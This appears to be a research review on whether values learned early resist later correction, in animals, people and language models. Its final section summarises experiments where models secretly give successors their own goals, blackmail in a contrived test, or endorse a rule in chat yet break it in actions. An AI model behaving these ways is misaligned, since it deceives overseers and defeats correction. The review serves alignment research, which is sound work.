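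A 2025 study of macaques, *Long-Term Effects of Adverse Maternal Care on Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal (HPA) Axis Function*, found that infants whose mothers maltreated them had altered stress hormones during their first year. The differences had disappeared by the middle of the juvenile period. This recovery is encouraging, but it happened before puberty, so something other than puberty must have returned these monkeys' stress hormones to normal.

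A more normal hormone response may not improve a teenager's life. *Pubertal stress recalibration and later social and emotional adjustment among adolescents* assessed 96 young people adopted from institutions and 117 who had not been adopted, at an average age of 16. Among the adoptees, those whose cortisol response had risen more during puberty had poorer social and emotional functioning two to four years later. The stronger response may have made them more sensitive to stress, or they may have had more to be stressed about. Either way, recovery in a hormone test doesn't show that behaviour has recovered, let alone values.

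### Reopened brains, restarted networks and resets

Releasing a brake in the brain is most like raising a network's learning rate again. Both leave existing knowledge unchanged at first but let later experience change it more. Nardou and colleagues found that psychedelics left the baseline activity of the connections they measured about the same, while restoring oxytocin's ability to weaken them. Resetting a network's weights is different because it erases what they stored, which none of the animal treatments does.

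Old learning may not survive after a sensitive period reopens. Nardou and colleagues did not test whether treated mice still remembered earlier lessons, and research on fear suggests that some lessons can disappear. If a rat repeatedly hears a sound it has learned to fear and nothing bad happens, its fear fades. In infant rats the fear tends to stay away, whereas adults tend to relapse, a sign that a trace of it remained. *From Resilience to Vulnerability* reports that after the nets in an adult rat's amygdala were broken down, the rat could unlearn fear as infants do. Lepow and colleagues describe similar results with ketamine and with common antidepressants, which led to a lasting loss of fear only when combined with this repeated exposure.

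So the treatment doesn't erase what was learned earlier, but the experience that follows it might. Training at a high learning rate can also erase what was learned earlier, as it apparently did in Ash and Adams's networks.

What a learner picks up when a sensitive period reopens depends on its experience, just as an agent relearns from its replay buffer after a reset. In rats with a lazy eye, an antidepressant restored full sight only when researchers also made the animals use the weak eye. Lepow and colleagues point out that many people take psychedelics recreationally without recovering from mental illness, and that some come to harm. Making an adult more open to new values would therefore carry a risk as well as a benefit, because the people around them could teach them contempt as easily as correct it.

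If brakes hold an early value in place, releasing them should make the value easier to change, even in someone with decades of experience supporting it. If accumulated evidence holds it in place, then the more experience has supported the value, the more contrary experience a person of any age should need to change it. A language model doesn't age, so only its training could make its early values hard to correct, and developers can change its training more easily than doctors can change a brain.

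## Whether people's values are hardest to change when learned early

Migration and changes of government have led whole groups of people to learn one set of attitudes growing up and later live among people who held another. Unlike the children in Romanian orphanages, most of these people did not lack care, so they are better evidence about the content of values. However, most of the studies can't fully separate the effect of age from other differences between the groups.

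### Immigrants who arrived at different ages

Minoura's *A Sensitive Period for the Incorporation of a Cultural Meaning System* (1992) was an early study of whether acculturation, the process of adapting to a new culture, has a sensitive period. Its participants were Japanese children growing up in the United States. By their own accounts, American experiences felt more natural to those who had moved before the age of 15 than to those who had moved later. But Cheung, Chudek and Heine (2011), in *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation*, point out that the participants were all of about high-school age when Minoura interviewed them. As in the Bucharest trial, those who had moved earlier had also spent longer in their new surroundings.

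Cheung and colleagues surveyed 232 immigrants from Hong Kong to Vancouver to separate the effects of age and length of stay. The participants were 18 to 60 years old, had arrived between the ages of 1 and 50, and had lived in Canada for 2 to 39 years. They rated statements about how strongly they identified with each culture, such as one about enjoying typical North American humour.

People who arrived in Canada young identified more with Canadian culture the longer they had lived there. The yearly gain was about 0.003 points smaller, on a nine-point scale, for each year later that they arrived. The published figures imply that someone who arrived at five gained roughly half a point per decade, and someone who arrived at 15 about a fifth of a point. For people who arrived after about age 14½, the gain was not statistically significant.

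That age is only where the gain became too small for a sample of this size to detect, and a larger sample would probably have put it later. It is not evidence that a sensitive period ends then, because the statistical model fitted a straight-line decline in the gain with age at arrival and so could not have shown a sudden drop.

The participants' current age is also a problem, because it equals age at arrival plus years in Canada. People of any background may lose interest in mainstream culture as they get older, and lose it faster in old age. If so, the model would tend to show smaller gains among people who arrived later, even if age at arrival made no difference. Comparing the immigrants with Canadians of the same ages who had never migrated would help to rule this out.

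A later online survey of 569 immigrants to the United States did not replicate the Vancouver result. People were more acculturated if they had arrived younger or stayed longer, but the rate at which they acculturated did not depend on their age at arrival. The case for a sensitive period in acculturation is therefore fairly weak. Even if the Vancouver result is right, the cause could be children's surroundings rather than their brains, because children who immigrate go to local schools and join local teams, while their parents may work and socialise mostly with other immigrants.

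Identification with Chinese culture did not depend on age at arrival or on time in Canada. The people who came to feel most Canadian apparently added a second culture without giving up the first. Abandoning a value, such as contempt for a group, is a different task and may be harder.

### Germans who went to school under Nazism

The Nazi government tried to teach children racial hatred in every school subject and in the compulsory Hitler Youth. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for the effects half a century later. They used surveys from 1996 and 2006 in which about 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents answered seven questions about Jews on a scale from 1 to 7. Respondents counted as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much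 influence in the world.

About 10 percent of Germans born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 3.6 percent of everyone else. After accounting for education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth estimated a gap of 5.8 percentage points. Part of that gap exists because Germans born after the war were less antisemitic. The 1930s generation was 3.9 points more likely to be committed antisemites than other people born before 1950.

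Generations are hard to compare because researchers want to separate the effects of age, current events and shared early experience, but, as Vaisey (2023) notes in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, they have only two real variables to do it with:

birth year = survey year − age

Survey results would look the same whether prejudice rose steadily as people aged, or rose with each calendar year and fell with each later year of birth. This problem affects only steady trends. Committed antisemitism was more than twice as common among people born in the 1930s as among those born in the 1920s or 1940s, and steady ageing can't produce such a peak.

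The low rate of committed antisemites among people born in the 1920s is surprising, since they spent more of their school years under Nazism. It comes entirely from men. Women born in the 1920s were also unusually likely to be committed antisemites, and both sexes had more negative views of Jews, on average, than other generations. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and were killed. As evidence, they found that in places with more antisemitic activity, fewer men born in the 1920s had survived to be surveyed.

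People who grew up under Nazi rule were more antisemitic decades later than people who were already adults in 1933. The adults lived through the same twelve years of Nazi rule, so the length of the regime can't explain the difference. This is some of the better evidence that age matters for values, but it doesn't isolate the effect of age, because the adults were not in school or the Hitler Youth and so received less of the teaching. The comparison is also limited because few of the adults were still alive in 1996.

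Surroundings also made a large difference. Voigtländer and Voth compared the surveys with votes for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Being born in the 1930s raised the chance of committed antisemitism by about 4 percentage points in places where those parties had won no votes, and their estimates imply a rise of about 8 points where the parties had won 10 percent. Children seem to have absorbed more of the Nazi message when the adults around them already believed it.

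The same surroundings may have sustained the prejudice after 1945. In towns where the 1930s generation was most antisemitic, people born after the war were more antisemitic too, even those born after 1975. A man who learned to hate Jews at ten and stayed in such a town could have heard the same opinions from his neighbours for the next fifty years, so his attitude may have lasted partly because he kept relearning it.

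Nobody asked this generation the same questions in 1945, so the surveys can't show how many of its members had changed their minds. Some may also have hidden their views, since open antisemitism had become unacceptable. If Germans who went to school after the war were better at giving the acceptable answer, the true difference between generations is smaller than it looks.

### East Germans after reunification

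East Germans experienced a clearer break between systems. They lived under Communism until 1990, when they joined West Germany's political and economic system. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used a survey that asked people in 1997 and 2002 whether the state or private organisations should provide financial security in five situations, such as unemployment and old age.

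In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to say the state should be responsible for people's financial security. Over the next five years the gap shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that, at that pace, it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification. They attributed about two thirds of the change to individuals changing their minds and one third to younger people replacing older ones.

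The gap was between 3 and 11 points among East Germans born after 1975, who had spent only their childhood and early teens under Communism, and between 21 and 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier, who were 18 or older when East Germany was founded. Four decades of adult life under Communism apparently affected these views more than a childhood under it did, which is close to the opposite of what we would expect if childhood were the decisive time.

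The finding may be compatible with the one about Nazism. What people are used to and what they stand to gain affect their opinions about who should pay for pensions more than they affect contempt for Jews. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that government transfers to the poorer East explained about a quarter of the gap. *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* reports that Turkish immigrants in western Germany, who had not lived under Communism, also favoured the state more than West Germans did on most of the five questions.

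*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) added results from 2017, which make the forecast of 20 to 40 years look too optimistic. The table shows results for the same 2,327 people in all three surveys. Zero means no difference between East and West Germans, and 0.4 corresponds to very roughly 15 percentage points.

| Who should provide security… | Gap in 1997 | Gap in 2002 | Gap in 2017 |
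|---|---|---|---|
| in unemployment | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| in illness | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| for families | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| in old age | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| for people needing care | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On three of the questions, these people's answers became more similar between 1997 and 2002. Their answers then barely changed for 15 years, and most of the remaining convergence in the population came from younger people replacing older ones.

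This pattern doesn't fit the idea, from the previous section, that people simply weigh all the evidence they have ever seen. The East Germans in the full survey had spent an average of about 30 years under Communism. For someone with that history, those years would have made up 81 percent of their experience in 1997, 71 percent in 2002 and 53 percent in 2017, so most of the convergence should have come after 2002. Perhaps people reconsidered their views while life around them was changing and stopped once it had settled down. The economic turmoil of the 1990s could also have shifted opinions temporarily.

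Migration may also explain part of the gap. About 3 million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and if they were the ones who most disliked state control, those who stayed would have favoured the state more from the beginning. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln replied to this objection that a gap caused only by migration would not shrink within individuals, and at first the gap did shrink this way. Since that has stopped, migration could account for some of what remains, although it alone doesn't explain why the gap is larger in older generations.

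Children can inherit their parents' attitude without having had the experience themselves. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with an East German parent were more likely to favour the state, though the difference was statistically significant on only two of the five questions. Being born in the East made no clear difference by itself. Young people's views also resembled their own parents' on all five questions, which suggests that family matters more than region.

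*How to explain the German East–West divide* reports that East and West Germans no longer differ in whether they consider democracy legitimate in general, but East Germans are still less satisfied with Germany's democracy and trust state institutions less. Researchers commonly attribute this to East Germans feeling unfairly treated since reunification, so these attitudes may be a response to what happened after Communism rather than a result of living under it.

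### Are adult attitudes settled?

According to the formative-years account, people are very open to new attitudes in adolescence and early adulthood and much less so afterwards. In 1989, the psychologist Jon Krosnick and the sociologist Duane Alwin found support for this in panel surveys, which questioned the same American voters several times. Because panels show whether individuals change, they avoid some of the problems of comparing generations.

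*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models of adult attitudes. In the settled dispositions model, each adult has a baseline formed earlier in life. A news story or a conversation may change someone's answer for a while, but the answer then drifts back to that baseline. In the active updating model, the changed answer becomes the new starting point.

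Suppose someone's agreement with a statement is 2 out of 5 in one survey and 4 in the next. If dispositions are settled, both answers are equally good clues to the baseline, so the best guess for the third survey is 3. If people update, the best guess is 4. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two models in one formula:

predicted third answer = α + β [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how well earlier answers predict later ones. A φ of 0.5 means dispositions are settled, and a φ near 1 means changes last.

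They applied the formula to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed American adults three times over four years. On the whole, the results fitted settled dispositions better. Most changes between interviews were temporary or were errors in answering. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults. It was also somewhat more common in public behaviour, such as going to church or supporting a party, than in private opinions.

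However, errors in people's answers push φ towards 0.5, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge, and the bias could be large. For example, suppose people's true attitudes change only in lasting ways. Their initial differences have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and each two-year interval adds independent changes with a variance of 0.1. If errors added 0.5 to the variance of each set of answers, the formula would give a φ of about 0.57, which would suggest that attitudes were almost settled. Yet after 20 years, the accumulated changes would contribute as much to the differences between people as their starting points did.

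The formula also doesn't detect a change that everyone shares, because the constant α absorbs it. If the whole population became equally more tolerant over four years, φ would be unaffected. And an attitude that is stable at 40 could have settled at 5 or at 25, so stability in adulthood doesn't show that childhood was the decisive period.

Longer panels show more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) analysed 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries. People changed in lasting ways as they moved through life, partly depending on their earlier experiences, but these changes were fairly small compared with the stable differences between people. Answers also fluctuated a lot from year to year, so a single change of answer is poor evidence of a change in values.

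The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers have focused on whether people change and neglected how much. If most adults shift a little over several decades, one researcher can correctly report that people change, and another can correctly report that people's earlier attitudes are still the best predictor of their present ones.

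Some changes in values may come from age alone. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a large study that found predictable shifts in people's values over a lifetime. A person who becomes less interested in excitement at 50 has not necessarily reconsidered anything they learned as a child. To show that someone has corrected an early value, researchers would need to compare them with people of the same age who never held it.

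### Later than infancy

The most important years for values probably come later than those for sight or attachment. If the Vancouver result is right, immigrants could still take on a new culture fairly quickly in their early teens. Women born in the 1920s, many of whom were teenagers under Nazism, kept unusually antisemitic views into old age. Kiley and Vaisey found that some Americans were still forming lasting attitudes in early adulthood. The later timing also fits Walasek and colleagues' suggestion about adolescent friendships.

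The evidence doesn't rule out an important role for early childhood. The youngest people born in the 1930s were about six when the Nazi regime fell, and Voigtländer and Voth cite research showing that preschool children already favour their own group. But their study grouped people by decade of birth, so we can't tell from the main results whether those who were six in 1945 were affected as much as those who were 15. Comparing people born in the first and second halves of the decade would be an easy and useful check, if the surveys included enough people from each half.

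Siblings who emigrate together would provide a stronger test. They share a family, a reason for leaving and a destination, and they have lived in the new country for the same length of time. Researchers could ask them about moral attitudes that differ between the two countries, and compare their answers with those of people the same ages in both. If those who moved at 12 had changed more than those who moved at 5 or 20, that would be good evidence for a sensitive period in adolescence. Researchers would still need to measure friendships and schooling, which differ between siblings of different ages.

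None of these studies shows a critical period for values. Judging by their results, values learned early will often last, especially when family and neighbours keep supporting them, but many people will still change. Individual change may also come in bursts, as it did for East Germans before 2002, so someone who has held a view for 15 years may still be able to give it up.

For a language model, the nearest equivalent to supportive neighbours is later training text that is consistent with what the model learned early. If a bad value lasts in a model whose later training text repeats it, the cause may be the repetition rather than the model having learned it early.

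## Whether values learned early persist in language models

Several research groups have added text about good and bad conduct at different points in a language model's training. Text used in base training (pretraining and midtraining together) can still affect a model's choices after post-training, but there is little sign of a critical period after which values can no longer be changed. Most of these experiments taught good values and checked whether they lasted, and few taught bad values and then tried to correct them.

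### Stories about well-behaved and misbehaving AI

People have written a great deal about AIs that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off, and a model acting as an AI assistant might imitate those AIs. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For some models, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training data. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

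The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the rest had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before post-training.

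| Change to the training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. The bad examples had only a small effect, and none in new situations, so the experiment is a weak test of whether a bad value can be corrected.

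All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The effect of base training lasted. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned answer 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on unchanged text. But the safety examples in post-training were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, not about deception or seeking power. Post-training that dealt with those problems directly might have closed the gap.

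After post-training, the model given bad examples throughout base training did *better* than the one trained on unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on a lot of bad behaviour gives a model a clearer representation of it, which makes it easier for post-training to target.

Other models saw the documents late, either only in midtraining or only in an extra stage that made up the last 1 percent of base training. After post-training, models given good examples in that last 1 percent chose the misaligned answer 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for models given them throughout. The first group had seen less than a tenth as much synthetic text as the second. Each condition had only one training run, so the two-point difference could easily be chance.

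Before post-training, examples given late in training had a larger effect than examples spread throughout it, whether they were good or bad. Some models given bad examples late stayed more misaligned after post-training, unlike the model given them from the start. If what a model learned first were hardest to correct, we would expect the opposite.

### Comments added from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a clearer advantage for starting early. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an AI assistant, and had another model add short first-person comments to about 10 percent of the pretraining documents, judging the preceding text by those principles. Some models saw the comments throughout training and others only in midtraining, but the comments, documents and post-training were the same for both groups.

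Among the largest models, which had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens, those that saw the comments throughout training followed the constitution better than those that saw them late. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, they chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often. Their choices put truthfulness and justice first, while the late group, like models that never saw the comments, favoured learning and creativity.

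This advantage may grow with scale. In models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the gap in risky choices was only about 4 points. However, models trained on the comments late were at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help.

Unlike Tice and colleagues, Minder and colleagues kept the amount of data equal, but their groups still differed in more than timing. The late group saw the comments during the cooldown at the end of pretraining, when developers normally lower the learning rate. It also trained on the comments separately from the documents around them. In a side experiment with the smaller model, comments spread throughout pretraining barely improved how well it followed the constitution when it did not also train on the harmful documents they discussed. Separating the comments from the documents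 could therefore partly explain the late group's disadvantage.

The models retained some of what they learned from the comments even when post-training never mentioned it. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model that had seen the comments throughout still cited that article 21 percent as often as it did after full post-training. A model that had never seen the comments didn't cite it at all.

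However, further training on 60,000 chemistry examples made all the models worse at following the constitution and at handling the dilemmas, although those trained on the comments throughout still did better than the others. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from post-training prevented most of this decline in every model.

### When to start safety training

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point more finely. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training. These data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and examples of refusing harmful requests. For some models, they also marked harmful text with a special tag. Before the safety data began, the models were trained only on safe text, and one model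 was trained only on safe text throughout.

The best starting point depended on the test. When the models generated text normally, starting after 20 or 60 percent usually made them safest. After extra training on maths problems, starting at about 20 percent worked best. But starting at 0 percent was best with SafeBeam, which considers several possible continuations and drops those most likely to lead to the harmful-text tag.

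SafeBeam works only if the model predicts the tag accurately, so it makes sense that more practice with the tag helps. Sam and colleagues suggest that for ordinary generation, a model needs a general grasp of language first, and that safety data introduced too soon may teach only shallow rules. They did not test this explanation. It also doesn't account for every result, because SafeBeam worked better with the later starts against attack text optimised by computer.

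Starting earlier also meant training on more safety data. The model that started at 0 percent of training received safety data over 600 billion tokens, while the one that started at 60 percent received it over only 240 billion. The additional data could therefore explain why the earliest start usually did best with SafeBeam, even if there is no sensitive period.

In ordinary generation, the model with the most safety data was not the safest, so a simple rule that more data makes a model safer can't explain the results. Sam and colleagues take this as evidence that timing itself matters, but it could also mean that too much safety data does harm. Either way, it counts against the idea that the very beginning of training is the best time to teach a model values. The model that received safety data from the start did worse on some tests than the model that first received it 20 percent of the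 way through training, even though it also received safety data at every stage when the other model did.

### Stances set by fine-tuning

A model's values can also change quickly after pretraining. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights through post-training. The researchers repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and had another model classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

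Supervised fine-tuning set most of the stances, often very early. When a Llama model with 3 billion weights was fine-tuned on WildChat, which contains real chatbot conversations, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of fine-tuning. The same model became more supportive when fine-tuned on Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions. These changes reflected the data, since 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

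The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. Bhatia and colleagues report little or no change in values with two popular datasets. That is mostly right, but one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points.

Ordinary preference data may have little effect because both answers usually take the same stance. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, each pair changes the weights in proportion to

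∇ log p(preferred answer) − ∇ log p(rejected answer)

where p is the probability the model gives to an answer. If both answers support immigration, the push towards support from the first is largely cancelled by the push away from it from the second. What remains is mostly about their other differences, such as length or tone.

To give the models a stronger signal, Bhatia and colleagues wrote a pair of answers for each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When DPO favored the supportive answers, it raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points. When it favored the opposing answers, it moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. If a critical period had ended after fine-tuning, these clearly contrasting pairs should have failed too. The weak results with ordinary pairs therefore came mainly from the data.

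Another method, PPO, hardly changed the stances even with clear contrasts. It penalises moving away from the fine-tuned model, and weakening that penalty allowed more change. Similarly, Constantinescu and colleagues' language models retained their first language only when the researchers penalised changes to important weights.

Fine-tuning also matters in much larger models. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind researchers fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash but skipped the later stages of post-training. The resulting models performed very similarly to the released ones on most safety tests. This shows that the later stages changed little, but it doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

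Removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data may not remove the trait they show. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that such filtering often works surprisingly badly in Gemini, including when the trait is blackmail in a contrived test. The trait could have come from pretraining, or the remaining examples could carry it in a less obvious form.

Later training stages can change a model's values more when developers design them to do so. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good conduct in realistic situations and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training did not cover.

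### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fine-tuned model tends to spring back towards what it learned in pretraining, a tendency the paper calls elasticity.

Their argument treats training as data compression, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by favouring its largest dataset. Suppose D₁ is the pretraining text, D₂ the much smaller set of alignment examples, and someone adds a little new data. Ji and colleagues prove that, in their idealised model and up to a constant factor,

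rate of damage to D₂ ≈ (size of D₁ / size of D₂) × rate of damage to D₁

Tice and colleagues trained their models on about 550 billion tokens in base training and 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning. By this formula, new data would damage what the models learned in fine-tuning roughly 140 times as fast as what they learned in base training. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both springs, but the stiffer one, which represents the larger dataset, stretches less.

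The formula depends only on the sizes of the datasets, and the proof treats the model as if it compressed all of them together, so their order makes no difference. On this account, pretraining is hard to undo because it uses so much data. A bad value taught only in the first week of training would be no harder to remove than one taught as briefly later, but one repeated throughout pretraining would be much harder to remove.

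Ji and colleagues tested elasticity by fine-tuning models with 2 and 7 billion weights on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster during the unsafe training. The same thing happened with models trained to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in versions of the small model TinyLlama that had trained for longer. However, a well-trained model started higher and so had further to fall, and the TinyLlama result could reflect the fragility that comes with overtraining.

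Ji and colleagues also saved models at several points during fine-tuning and compared training a model forward to the next saved state with training it back to an earlier one. Moving back gave a lower loss in every comparison, but the difference ranged from a negligible 0.0002 to 0.096. Returning to a state may also be easier simply because the model has been there before, whatever its pretraining. They acknowledge that they did not test elasticity across the whole of pretraining and alignment, and that their proof assumes a particular distribution of data.

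Text seen late in training also seems to have more effect than its volume alone would suggest. Tice and colleagues' models saw about 11 times as much synthetic text when it was included throughout base training as when it was added only at the end, yet the late text worked almost as well.

### 164 examples against 190 million tokens

A few clear examples can override even a thoroughly taught value. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can either follow a charter that shares the work fairly or pick the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter.

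They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. But when 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2 percent) favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, it followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

Midtraining determined the model's choices only while the fine-tuning examples were compatible with different choices, just as early training did in Kleinman and colleagues' table-filling task. *Model spec midtraining* similarly reports that two models with identical fine-tuning learned different values because their midtraining documents had explained the desired behaviour differently. In further tests by Anthropic, 41 million tokens of this midtraining reduced harmful actions at every amount of fine-tuning tried, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.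 That fine-tuning was meant to agree with the midtraining, whereas Baines and colleagues' 164 fine-tuning examples contradicted their model's midtraining.

The reversal was weaker in the other direction. A model midtrained to pick the cheapest crew did so 92 percent of the time, and 46 percent after 164 examples that favoured the charter. Perhaps pretraining had already inclined the model to save money, in which case elasticity would help explain the difference. But the model trained on the charter had learned it only recently, so its quick reversal doesn't show that a value from pretraining would be as easy to change.

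Training unrelated to a value can also weaken it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making. The model scored 77 percent on a 26-question test of compassion. A model trained on a similar number of questions and answers about animals scored 40 percent, but it also learned from far fewer tokens (0.19 million instead of 5.12 million).

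The researchers then trained both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 48 and 42 percent, and after 5,000 both were about 52 percent. The first model lost much of its compassion, but its advantage disappeared partly because the second improved.

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a large gap remained after far more post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training could explain this. Their model had already been instruction-trained when it saw the documents, while Tice and colleagues started with models that had not. Tice and colleagues also used at least 100 times as much synthetic text, which may matter more than the order.

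### Corrections that work in chat but not elsewhere

Some bad behaviour is easy to reverse. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced much of this to patterns of activity inside the model, including one that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Training the model on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the misalignment, even if the data had nothing to do with values.

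That is encouraging, but the bad behaviour in these models was new and came after long training that was mostly good. Elasticity predicts that such a model should recover quickly, but that a model whose bad values came from pretraining should not, because further training would tend to bring those values back.

A correction may also hold only in the setting where developers made it. According to Brazilek and Tidmarsh, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of later fine-tuning on misaligned models did not carry over beyond chat-like situations. A model could therefore give good answers in conversation and still behave badly when it uses tools or carries out a long task.

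Baines and colleagues found a similar gap between what models said and what they did. The model that followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the one that followed it 13 percent of the time gave much the same answers in chat. Both could explain the charter and endorsed it about equally, so chat tests alone would have missed the change. In a version with reinforcement learning and written reasoning, a model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew.

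The evidence on whether midtraining improves behaviour outside chat is mixed. Baines and colleagues report that OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found no clear gains in realistic tasks, and that most of the effects faded during later reasoning training. By their account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Teaching Claude Why*. Documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude improved the model's conduct in tasks where it acted on its own, and the improvement could survive reinforcement learning.

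### Timing, amount, recency and learning rate

None of the experiments on base training isolates the effect of timing.

| Study | Comparison | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Synthetic documents throughout, or only at the end | The early group saw about 11 times as much synthetic text |
| Minder and colleagues | Comments throughout, or only in midtraining | Probably the learning rate, and whether the model trained on the documents at the same time |
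| Sam and colleagues | Safety data from 0, 20 or 60 percent | Earlier starts meant more safety data |

These studies also share a more basic problem. In every "early" group, the added text continued until the end of pretraining or close to it, so the studies in effect compared long exposure with short exposure. A test of early learning needs a group that receives the text only at the start. Without one, we can't tell whether the effects of the early text lasted or the later text kept renewing them.

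The learning rate may help explain why Tice and colleagues had more success with late text than Minder and colleagues did. Tice and colleagues raised the rate again at the start of midtraining, while Minder and colleagues' late comments came during the cooldown. This fits the prediction from the blurred-image experiments that corrections should work better at a high learning rate. But the studies also used different texts, tests and model sizes, so the comparison is only suggestive. Late comments did improve resistance to jailbreaks, so the model could still learn something from them at the rate used.

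A fair test would insert the bad text as a single block at a different point in each model's pretraining. The learning rate would stay constant, and the gap between the bad text and the correction would be the same for every model.

### More like swapped labels than blur

Most of the evidence suggests that values behave like the high-level faults in image networks, such as upside-down pictures or swapped labels, which later training corrected easily. Brief fine-tuning changed the stances of Bhatia and colleagues' models, and 164 examples reversed the choices of a model trained on millions of words about the charter. The model that Tice and colleagues trained with bad examples even ended up better than the one trained on unchanged text, as we might expect if it had learned the right distinctions and only needed to reverse its preference.

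The patterns of activity linked to emergent misalignment also seem to be fairly high-level. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that patterns for manipulation, sarcasm and requests to break rules became stronger in misaligned models, and those for refusal and empathy became weaker. These changes were clearest in the middle layers, while the early layers mostly processed the structure of the prompt. In the speech models, by contrast, traces of a forgotten language were strongest in the lowest layers.

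Sam and colleagues found a possible exception. Before post-training, their model trained only on safe text was the least safe of their models when it generated text in the ordinary way. Like a network trained on blurred images, it may not have learned a distinction it needed, here between harmful and harmless requests. If so, removing every bad example from pretraining could make good values harder to teach. But the researchers did not test how much later training would repair the problem, so the deficit may not last.

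Minder and colleagues' results fit this account less easily. Comments added late in training made their models more resistant to jailbreaks but did not improve their choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Resisting jailbreaks may require only a change in when the model refuses, while judging a new dilemma may require distinctions that take longer to learn. If that is right, correcting a model's general sense of what matters could take longer than correcting its opinion on one topic.

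### Have any of these models been corrected?

Correction looks achievable if it means getting a model to behave like one that never had the bad training. After ordinary post-training, the model that Tice and colleagues trained on bad examples did better than the baseline, although it had only a slight bad tendency before that. Models with emergent misalignment can also recover with little data.

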